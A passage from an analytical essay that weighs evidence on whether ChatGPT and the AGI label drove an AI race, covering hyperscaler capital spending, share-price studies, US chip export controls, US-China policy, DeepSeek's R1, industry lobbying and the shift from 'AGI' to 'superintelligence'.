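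The same paper tests whether venture capital led to hiring. Its index of AI hiring, a median across 27 countries, was negative from 2021 to 2023 and rose only in 2024. Countries with more venture capital in one year had more AI hiring in the next, but the result was barely statistically significant and disappeared without controls for differences between countries and years. No study seems to isolate ChatGPT's effect on venture funding. One could estimate it by comparing start-ups that worked on language with otherwise similar ones that did not, although many companies changed their descriptions after the launch.

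Capital expenditure looks more like a race. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which adds Oracle to the four firms, puts growth at 70% a year since March 2023. At that rate, the five would spend $770 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that spending was still on this path.

But that trend starts from a low point. The four firms spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, partly because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic. From 2020 to 2022 their spending had grown by about 26% a year. Continued growth at that rate would give roughly $190 billion for 2023, $240 billion for 2024, $300 billion for 2025 and $380 billion for 2026. Actual spending was well below this projection in 2023 and close to it in 2024. It first rose clearly above the projection in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, when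 it was nearly 40% higher. In 2026 it may be almost twice the projected amount.

In the year when the four firms' spending was flat, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Other companies were buying chips too, but much of the increase must have come from these four, which evidently paid for the chips at first by spending less on other things. ChatGPT therefore changed what the firms invested in before it changed how much they invested. Their total spending rose later, when they had revenue from AI and had seen several more generations of models.

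The long delay makes ChatGPT's share of the later spending hard to judge. By 2025 the firms had an ordinary reason to build, because their customers were short of computing power. They also had a reason typical of a race, which was the risk of investing too little. Sundar Pichai, quoted by Silicon Canals, said that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". A company that reasons this way will spend more than its current customers require. But Pichai didn't mention a rival in that remark, and he could have meant the risk of losing customers or of losing a race.

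The spending is unusually large, whatever the motive. The five companies' share of all capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 would be for AI, Silicon Canals reports. The proportion was certainly lower before 2022, when much of the money went into warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so AI spending has grown faster than total capital expenditure.

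### Share prices

Share prices react within days, so they are easier to connect to an event. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) summarises the first studies. In the best known, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4% a day more than shares in the least exposed. But Blomkvist, Qiu and Zhao (2023) found negative returns in industries highly susceptible to automation.

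Both results can be right. A company gains if AI does its employees' work cheaply, and loses if its customers can use AI instead of buying from it. Education companies, for instance, did badly after the launch. Neither result shows that anyone raced to build general AI, because a company can profit from ChatGPT without spending anything on AI research.

On the day ChatGPT launched, the chairman of the Federal Reserve signalled that American interest rates would rise more slowly, and the market went up by about 3%. Technology shares usually gain most from such news, so estimates of ChatGPT's effect that do not adjust for it may include some of the Federal Reserve's. Investors may also have needed weeks to react to the launch, because hardly anyone expected the chatbot to become so popular.

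Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Because the technology itself had not changed, the ban provided a cleaner test of the value of access. During the ban, shares in Italian companies that relied more on such tools did worse than shares in those that relied less. This suggests that investors valued access to the product, as well as the knowledge that such a product was possible.

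Some studies in the review offer evidence on whether a name alone attracts money. Pietrzak (2023) found that share prices hardly moved when companies mentioned ChatGPT in their official filings, and Bughin (2023) found significant gains only for firms that had invested substantially in AI. But several studies found that the prices of AI-themed cryptocurrency tokens rose after ChatGPT's launch, although most of the tokens had no connection with OpenAI. These studies tested the name "ChatGPT" and the term "AI", but nobody seems to have tested the AGI label in the same way, for example by measuring how a company's share price changes when it first declares AGI as its goal.

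*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies 29 later demonstrations, all releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The researchers used the 13 weeks before each release to estimate each American company's "AI beta", which measures how strongly its shares move with the amount of AI that people use. They then subtracted the return on a group of companies with low betas from the return on a group with high betas, and averaged the difference over the 29 releases. They did this for three short periods, the longest of which ended five trading days after the release, and adjusted for movements of the whole market and other known influences, such as company size and profitability.

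Companies with high AI betas did better around the releases. So investors were still learning from new models years after ChatGPT, and on average what they learned made them more optimistic about AI. Thirteen weeks of data give only a noisy estimate of any one company's beta, though averaging over many companies reduces the noise. A rival's announcement could also fall within the same few days as a release, since there was about one release a month. The study's data begin in January 2024, so it can't show whether investors paid less attention to such releases before ChatGPT.

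Higher share prices can lead to more spending because they make it cheaper for a company to raise money. This mattered little at first for the largest firms, which could pay for data centres from their profits, but it matters more now. Epoch AI compares the five firms' capital expenditure with the cash their businesses generate, and notes that on present trends the spending will use up all of that cash. The firms would then need money from lenders and shareholders, whose willingness to provide it depends on what they believe about AI.

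### What the models could do

A faster race should eventually make models improve faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct solutions.

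The acceleration came 22 months after ChatGPT and followed a change of method, so it is weak evidence that the launch had an effect. The launch may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI had far more money for research in 2024 than it would have had without its chatbot, and trying out reinforcement learning on this scale took a great deal of computing power. But the index can't show whether the idea would have taken longer with a smaller budget. The comparison with 6 points also exaggerates the gain from the method, because developers put less effort into the older kind of model once they had a better one.

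### Why the series disagree

Chip sales could grow sixfold in a year while the largest training runs kept to their usual schedule, partly because most AI chips do not train frontier models. Once ChatGPT had a hundred million users, OpenAI needed chips to answer their questions, and so did every company that copied it. Meta and Google also use AI chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI chips for all purposes combined at the end of 2025.

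Training compute was also growing faster than the big firms' capital expenditure before ChatGPT. By the timing formula, a one-off rise of 50% would put capital expenditure 21 months ahead of its earlier trend, but training compute only three and a half months ahead, a lead far too small to detect among a few large models.

The missing effect on training may also appear later. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year by taking a growing share of the world's total, which has been growing about threefold a year. At the end of 2025 the two companies had perhaps 15% to 20% of the chips in operation. At these rates they would have about 80% within five years, according to Epoch AI. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total. If the surge of 2023 left the total eleven months ahead of where it would have been, the two companies'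 largest models would then be about eleven months ahead too.

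## 2023 to 2025: the AGI race between the United States and China

The American government banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to Chinese firms on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese firms therefore could not buy those chips when AI chip sales surged in 2023. The ban shows that the two countries were already competing over AI before ChatGPT's release, which many people say started the race. ChatGPT and the AGI label could still have changed what officials thought they were competing for.

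### The export controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates American exports, explained the ban in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules covered powerful AI chips, supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips in China. Officials said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. One official mentioned China's aim, set in its 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030, but nobody mentioned AGI.

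Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had announced the principle behind the ban. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the bureau quoted this phrase when it briefed the public on the new rules. Sullivan named AI as one of several important computing technologies and didn't mention AGI either.

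Later accounts give AI a larger part. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, and that the scaling laws worried its officials. ChinaTalk's interview with one of Biden's AI advisers, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, also credits a small White House team with understanding scaling early. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, claiming that officials already feared China would reach AGI first.

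These accounts all date from after ChatGPT, when people could take pride in having seen the importance of AI early. But the rules themselves support Miller's account. They defined the banned chips partly by how fast the chips exchange data with other chips, which matters most when thousands of them train one model. So OpenAI's research on scaling probably influenced the controls, although ChatGPT cannot have. It is much less certain whether officials were thinking of AGI in particular.

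The United States would probably have imposed some controls without any of this research. It had restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei since 2019, and in 2021 a national commission on AI recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) explains American measures between 2017 and 2023 as a response to China's growing power and the threat it seemed to pose. Concern about AI more likely affected which chips were banned and how strict the ban was.

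### How AGI entered official language

Chinese leaders used the term first. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, called on the country to take the development of 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) seriously and to guard against its risks. A month later the city of Beijing published 21 measures to promote it. ChatGPT probably prompted both documents, since they appeared within six months of its release, while Chinese firms were rushing to release their own chatbots.

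English translations usually give the Chinese term as "artificial general intelligence". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is closer and suggests a technology with uses in many industries. Beijing's measures fit this reading because they dealt largely with computing power, data, large language models, and uses such as medicine and public services. An American official who read the usual translation could easily have concluded that China had the same goal as OpenAI.

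In Washington, the idea spread first through advisers and officials. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, senior members of the Biden administration became more concerned that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give the first country to have it a lasting advantage over all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 Axios report that every move had been "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". That month the administration proposed new limits on chip sales to most of the world. An analyst who supported the limits told TIME that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had announced on 20 December, had led many people in Washington to expect AGI sooner. But the administration released the rules 24 days after OpenAI announced o3, too soon for the model to have prompted them.

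In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most explicit call for a race. It recommended first that Congress create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It also proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and priority for AI in defence supplies. The commission has no budget for such a programme, and Congress did not create one.

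OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a project with no government funding, at the White House on 21 January 2025. They said they would spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI and protect national security, and described it as a way to develop AGI. But journalists had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, and construction at the first site, in Texas, had started in mid-2024. The companies wanted the computing power before they had the president's support, so national rivalry didn't start the project, though it may have helped them get permits and electricity.

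Six months later the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its first sentence refers to "global dominance" in AI, but the administration took winning to mean that other countries would use American chips, models and standards. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said that victory meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a change from protecting America's lead in chips to exploiting it abroad.

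The policy on chips changed with the goal. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that by September 2025 the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate all others would be very unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. The AGI label therefore probably made American officials more willing to deny China chips, although they talked of a race with China with or without it.

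### Who promoted the race

Transformer's article draws partly on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They traced how technology firms used the race with China in advertisements, white papers, congressional hearings and submissions to government. The article adds interviews with China specialists.

An early example of a company using competition with China to seek public money comes from OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep pace. One official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman had the AGI label and the threat of China but no famous product, and he could not persuade the officials to provide the money.

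Other firms cited competition from China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright on the text it uses for training. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

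Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the armed forces, had an even more direct interest. They urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, about 31% a year. Transformer notes that Scale won a $249 million contract and Palantir contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Palantir figure exaggerates the gain, because the army's agreement caps spending at $10 billion over ten years and replaced 75 existing contracts.

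This is good evidence that companies promoted the race and stood to profit from it, but weaker evidence that they changed policy. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft infers from the lobbyists' persistence that the argument works, but arguments are easy to repeat and lobbyists use several at once. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, although Ted Cruz, its chief sponsor, had presented the ban as necessary to beat China. Trump attempted something similar by executive order that December.

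Companies also used China to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed selling advanced chips to China, calling it "mortgaging our future as a country". Nvidia, which made the chips, said America would win by "sharing our technologies with the world". Biden's officials chose the first policy and Trump's chose the second, a difference better explained by whom each administration listened to than by fear of China alone. Several of Biden's advisers came from research groups that studied AI's most extreme dangers, while Trump's came largely from technology investment.

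Transformer discloses that its own main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the research groups that influenced Biden's policy, so its account of them is not just an attack on its opponents. But the article wrongly lists model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among the exports restricted in October 2022. The government first tried to control them in January 2025.

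American officials also had reasons, independent of AGI and lobbyists, to worry about China. China's armed forces had been investing in AI since 2014, and its police used AI for surveillance. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. In a review of research on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that security concerns among officials and policy experts largely drove the idea, though critics of the idea also pointed to commercial interests.

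The two motives are hard to separate even in evidence about security. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations that targeted American debates about AI. The threat may be real, but OpenAI was also building data centres that many Americans opposed. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a threat. The firms probably amplified an existing concern and used it to promote policies that suited them.

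### Whether China was trying to build AGI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the actual AGI race is mostly among American companies.

The best evidence for his view is "AI Plus", the Chinese government's main AI policy, published in August 2025. It set a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% take-up by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party asks what a technology can do for its economic and political goals in five years. Transformer also reports no concerted government attempt to pool the country's computing power,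 which a state project to build AGI would require. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI but does not commit the government to any of them.

Other specialists think this misses much of China's effort. William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued for years that China does seek AGI, by several routes including brain research and robots. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, believes a general intelligence must act in the physical world. Someone who counts only large language models and data centres would overlook his work.

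Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. DeepSeek, which the investment fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, says its mission is to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity". At first it operated in line with that mission, using money from Liang's fund, employing researchers, and making little effort to sell products. The heads of Alibaba and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised only around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, compared with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

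American export controls limited what Chinese firms could buy, so their low spending does not prove low ambition. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the researcher Lindsay Gorman quoted Liang in a debate as saying that the ban on advanced chips had held DeepSeek back, and never a lack of money. China also has a reason to define success differently. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. A government in China's position would be wise to concentrate on factories and applications, whatever it thought of AGI.

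China therefore had firms that wanted AGI and a government that supported AI for other reasons. The government did not behave as if the first country to build AGI would win everything. American officials who assumed otherwise were attributing to China a belief common in their own country.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

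DeepSeek also explained how it had trained the model. The program answered each problem several times, and simple rules scored the answers. Each answer then received the value

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its own score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right answer gets 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely. The method needs no second network to judge how promising each situation is, which saves computing power. A preliminary version called R1-Zero, which learned its reasoning without worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a well-known American mathematics exam.

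Investors reacted a week later, after DeepSeek's free app had become the most downloaded in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the market (β = 2, with α close to zero), their abnormal return was −17 − 2 × (−1.5), or −14%.

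Investors apparently feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only $5.6 million. That figure excluded research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. It had also been public for a month, so investors were reacting more to the public's discovery of DeepSeek than to the technical news, much as interest in GPT-3 had begun weeks after the paper. If they had expected R1 to set off a larger spending race, Nvidia's shares should have risen. The shares regained about 9% the next day.

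The companies that bought the chips kept spending.

| Company | Planned capital spending | Announced in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $80 billion in the year to June 2025 | 3 January |
| Meta | $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025 | 24 January |
| Alphabet | about $75 billion in 2025 | 4 February |
| Amazon | about $100 billion in 2025 | 6 February |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years | 24 February |

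The four American plans total about $320 billion. Microsoft and Meta had announced theirs before the market fell, and Alphabet and Amazon are very unlikely to have rewritten their budgets in little more than a week. The four spent about $416 billion that year. Part of the difference comes from how leases and financial years are counted, and the rest from increases later in 2025, when the firms said they were short of computing power for their customers. R1 did not reduce their spending, and there is little sign that it led them to spend more.

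After R1, firms changed their justification for needing more chips. They had previously said that better models were expensive. Now Satya Nadella of Microsoft cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. By this reasoning, cheaper AI would lead people to use so much more of it that companies would need more chips.

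Politicians also used R1 to justify plans they already had. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump had cancelled the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, as his party had promised the previous summer. Amodei argued that R1 made export controls more important, while opponents took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and sold legally in China until October 2023, so its success was poor evidence of whether the stricter rules that followed would work.

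*DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the race towards artificial general intelligence* (Ledeatte, 2025) predicted that competition from DeepSeek would probably speed up progress at the expense of safety. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, as Altman had indicated before R1 appeared, although his statement on 27 January that the company would "pull up some releases" had seemed to confirm the prediction. R1 had a clearer effect on openness. Altman soon said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, and in August the company released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, promised in February to make its next model open.

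R1's effect on investment may have been larger in China. Alibaba's investment plan exceeded everything it had spent on cloud computing and AI in the previous ten years, and its chief executive named AGI as the company's main goal. The announcement came a month after R1's release and a week after President Xi had met leading entrepreneurs, including Liang. Alibaba already had strong models, so it would have invested heavily in any case, but R1 made it easier to believe that a Chinese firm could compete at the frontier. The state's largest investment announcement, the state-owned Bank of China's plan to put a trillion yuan into the AI industry over five years, came three days after R1's release and must have been prepared beforehand. The state also became more protective. By March, American newspapers were reporting that China had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United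 States.

### Racing when it may not pay

A country can race without good reason, and seeing a rival race is not enough reason to try to outdo it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the situation to chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares it to rival cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

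The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss any agreement to slow down as hopeless. Both arguments assume that going fast benefits the country that does it. If it does not, slowing down would be in each country's own interest, and the rival may be easier to persuade than people assume.

A simple calculation, which is not Grace's own, shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one country is already racing. A second country values a safe AGI of its own at 100, a safe AGI built by its rival at s, and a disaster at 0. If it goes slowly, the rival wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If it races too, each has an even chance of winning, but the haste raises the chance of disaster to 50%. Its expected results are

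slow: 0.8 × s

fast: 0.5 × (100 + s) / 2

If s is 60, going slowly is worth 48 and racing 40. If s is 20, going slowly is worth 16 and racing 30. Racing is the better choice only when s is below about 45, so the country has to regard a rival's victory as quite bad. If racing raised the chance of disaster only from 20% to 25%, it would be better for any s below about 88.

Grace is right that the existence of racers does not settle whether racing is wise. But anyone who thinks AGI is easy to control, or that a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, can agree with her on this and still want to race. Her case is stronger for governments than for companies. OpenAI gained a huge business by releasing ChatGPT early, and Anthropic lost business by waiting, whatever the effect on everyone else. Governments also have a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress funded a race against a Japanese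 project that turned out to be taking the wrong approach.

Her argument does not show that the AI race is imaginary, since countries can race by mistake.

### Whether talk of AGI makes the race seem inevitable

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI gives AI development a "veneer of inevitability". Stopping any one company seems pointless if another will build AGI anyway. The institute says the promise of AGI also keeps investors paying for ever larger models. In its view, people who warn that AGI could be catastrophic help the companies too, because their warnings make the systems seem powerful and give the United States a reason to keep them from China.

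There is direct evidence that some people reasoned this way. In 2015 Altman said one reason to start OpenAI was that somebody would almost certainly build AI, and Biden's officials tightened chip controls partly because of warnings about what AGI could do. But AI Now exaggerates when it says companies constantly claim AGI is "months or weeks away". In the post it cites, Altman says only that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

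The change of president is a rough test of whether the race depended on belief in AGI. If it did, it should have weakened when officials who doubted that AGI was near took over. Instead, they put the race in the title of their Action Plan, and private AI investment in the United States rose by 160% in 2025. The race had also been a political argument before most politicians had heard of AGI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that industry had used the race to argue against regulation since the mid-2010s. Losing seemed more final to people who believed the race would end with AGI, but the race could continue without that belief.

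The label may matter more if it changes what China does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese retaliation each lead to more of the other. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

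China's national chip fund is one place to look for the snowball effect. The government and its partners put about 139 billion yuan into the first round in 2014, 204 billion into the second in 2019, and 344 billion into the third in May 2024, after the American controls. If the third round had grown by the same percentage as the second, it would have been about 300 billion. The extra 44 billion yuan, roughly $6 billion, is a crude estimate of the response, since it is based on only two earlier rounds and leaves out local governments and companies. It is also a response to losing access to chips, which China would have needed for phones, cars and weapons even without any talk of AGI.

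## 2025 and 2026: new labels, and demonstrations that led to calls for a slower pace

By 2025, several company heads had stopped using the AGI label. If the label was driving the competition, investment should have weakened when they did. In 2026, companies responded to some of the most striking demonstrations of AI by pausing work instead of speeding up, which provides a similar test of whether demonstrations drove the competition.

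### Who stopped saying AGI

Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved away from the AGI label early, writing about "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He explained in a note that he found AGI an imprecise term that had picked up too much hype. He promised no less under the new name, by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

In June 2025, Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any person. That August, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Mark Zuckerberg had named general intelligence as Meta's goal in January 2024. In June 2025, he put the company's AI work into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November.

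The American government went further on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House said the new term captured the technology's promise and rapid progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term. But when the two presidents met again in November, Xi still used "artificial intelligence", according to a report in Chinese state media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

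Spending kept rising through all of this, but the new name did not start Meta's increase. In April 2025, two months before adopting the name, the company raised the midpoint of its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $5.5 billion. In July, a month after the change, it raised the midpoint by only another $1 billion.

This test of the label is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone who dropped "AGI" replaced it with something at least as grand. It shows that companies could do without the term, but they may still have needed some promise about the future. A better test would be a company that promised nothing beyond its present products and still raised money as easily as the others. Oracle comes closest, since it mainly rents out data centres to AI developers, but OpenAI is one of its largest customers, so Oracle's ability to raise money may still depend partly on OpenAI's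 promises.

The columnist M.G. Siegler made the same point in passing. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), he called the competition a race "To AGI. Or RSI. For talent. Or the best models," without settling on one goal. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### The AGI clause

The term AGI had legal force in one contract, between OpenAI and Microsoft. Their original agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology that OpenAI developed before it reached AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when that had happened. In principle, OpenAI could have denied its largest investor rights to later technology by declaring that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, whose company stood to lose from such a declaration, said in February 2025 that for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself was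 "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The two companies also seem to have agreed on a financial definition of AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites a press report that they would count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. This threshold has little to do with how general a machine's abilities are, since a very good advertising system could meet it and a general intelligence that its owner gave away would not.

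The contract also restricted Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, said it had prevented the company from pursuing AGI on its own. A new agreement on 28 October 2025 lifted this restriction, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days later. The agreement also required an independent expert panel to confirm any declaration of AGI, and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on its technical progress, which left few terms that a declaration of AGI would affect.

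This is the clearest case of the AGI label changing what a company did, and it slowed Microsoft down. Microsoft had the money and chips to build frontier models, but for several years it agreed to leave the most ambitious work to OpenAI. The slowdown came from a contract restriction, which the lawyers could have tied to "superintelligence" or a limit on training compute instead. They needed a term for the point at which the partnership would change, and they chose "AGI", the term in OpenAI's mission.

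### Promises that do not expire

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of AGI survives so many changes of name and date because it is "deep hype". Ordinary technology hype concerns a product that people will soon be able to try, so it ends in success or disappointment. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. That promise is nearly impossible to check in the present, so it can keep attracting money for much longer.

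He studies essays, interviews, testimony and company documents by people such as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and sorts the uncertainties in them into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. In his account, each uncertainty leaves room for what he calls a sociotechnical fiction, an imagined future that people accept because scientists and engineers present it. Venture capitalists then gain from the vagueness, because a promise with no fixed content can appeal to many different investors.

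Belsunces Gonçalves supports his claims about investment mainly by presenting the promises alongside the funding rounds. He notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, a record for a private technology company, although nobody agreed on what AGI was or whether it was possible. This shows that investors tolerated the uncertainty, but not that they invested because of the promise of AGI. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users by then, which may also have attracted them. He doesn't compare companies that promised AGI with similar ones that did not. He also suggests that predicted dates shift with funding cycles, but doesn't check this by comparing the dates of predictions with those of funding rounds.

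Some of the promises are also easier to check than his theory allows. He cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. If 2028 passes without AGI, that forecast will look worse, though a single outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong. The paper is also careless with dates. It places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. The order matters because he argues that excitement builds from one event to the next.

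*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays by rival chief executives, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the following month. Barkett reads both closely, paying attention to what each leaves out, and finds the same four moves in both.

Amodei and Altman both distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. Both present AI as the next step in history rather than the result of decisions by particular firms. Altman reduces decades of research and investment to the words "deep learning worked". Both admit risks, but these never change their conclusions. Both describe a future that only companies like theirs could deliver, while hardly mentioning investors, competitors or revenue.

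Barkett thinks the similarity comes partly from the position the two firms share, since their leaders have different personalities and good commercial reasons to sound different. He concedes that imitation may explain some of it, as Amodei had time to read Altman's essay before publishing his own. He has no data on investment. He mentions a sceptic's view that talk of inevitability keeps company valuations high, and calls it correct but incomplete. He also says he cannot tell from his method whether readers believed either essay.

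Barkett's examples are still useful evidence on the label, because they show the same promise under three different names. He treats both texts as visions of AGI, but Amodei had deliberately avoided that term, and the most quoted prediction in Altman's essay is that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

### Revenue

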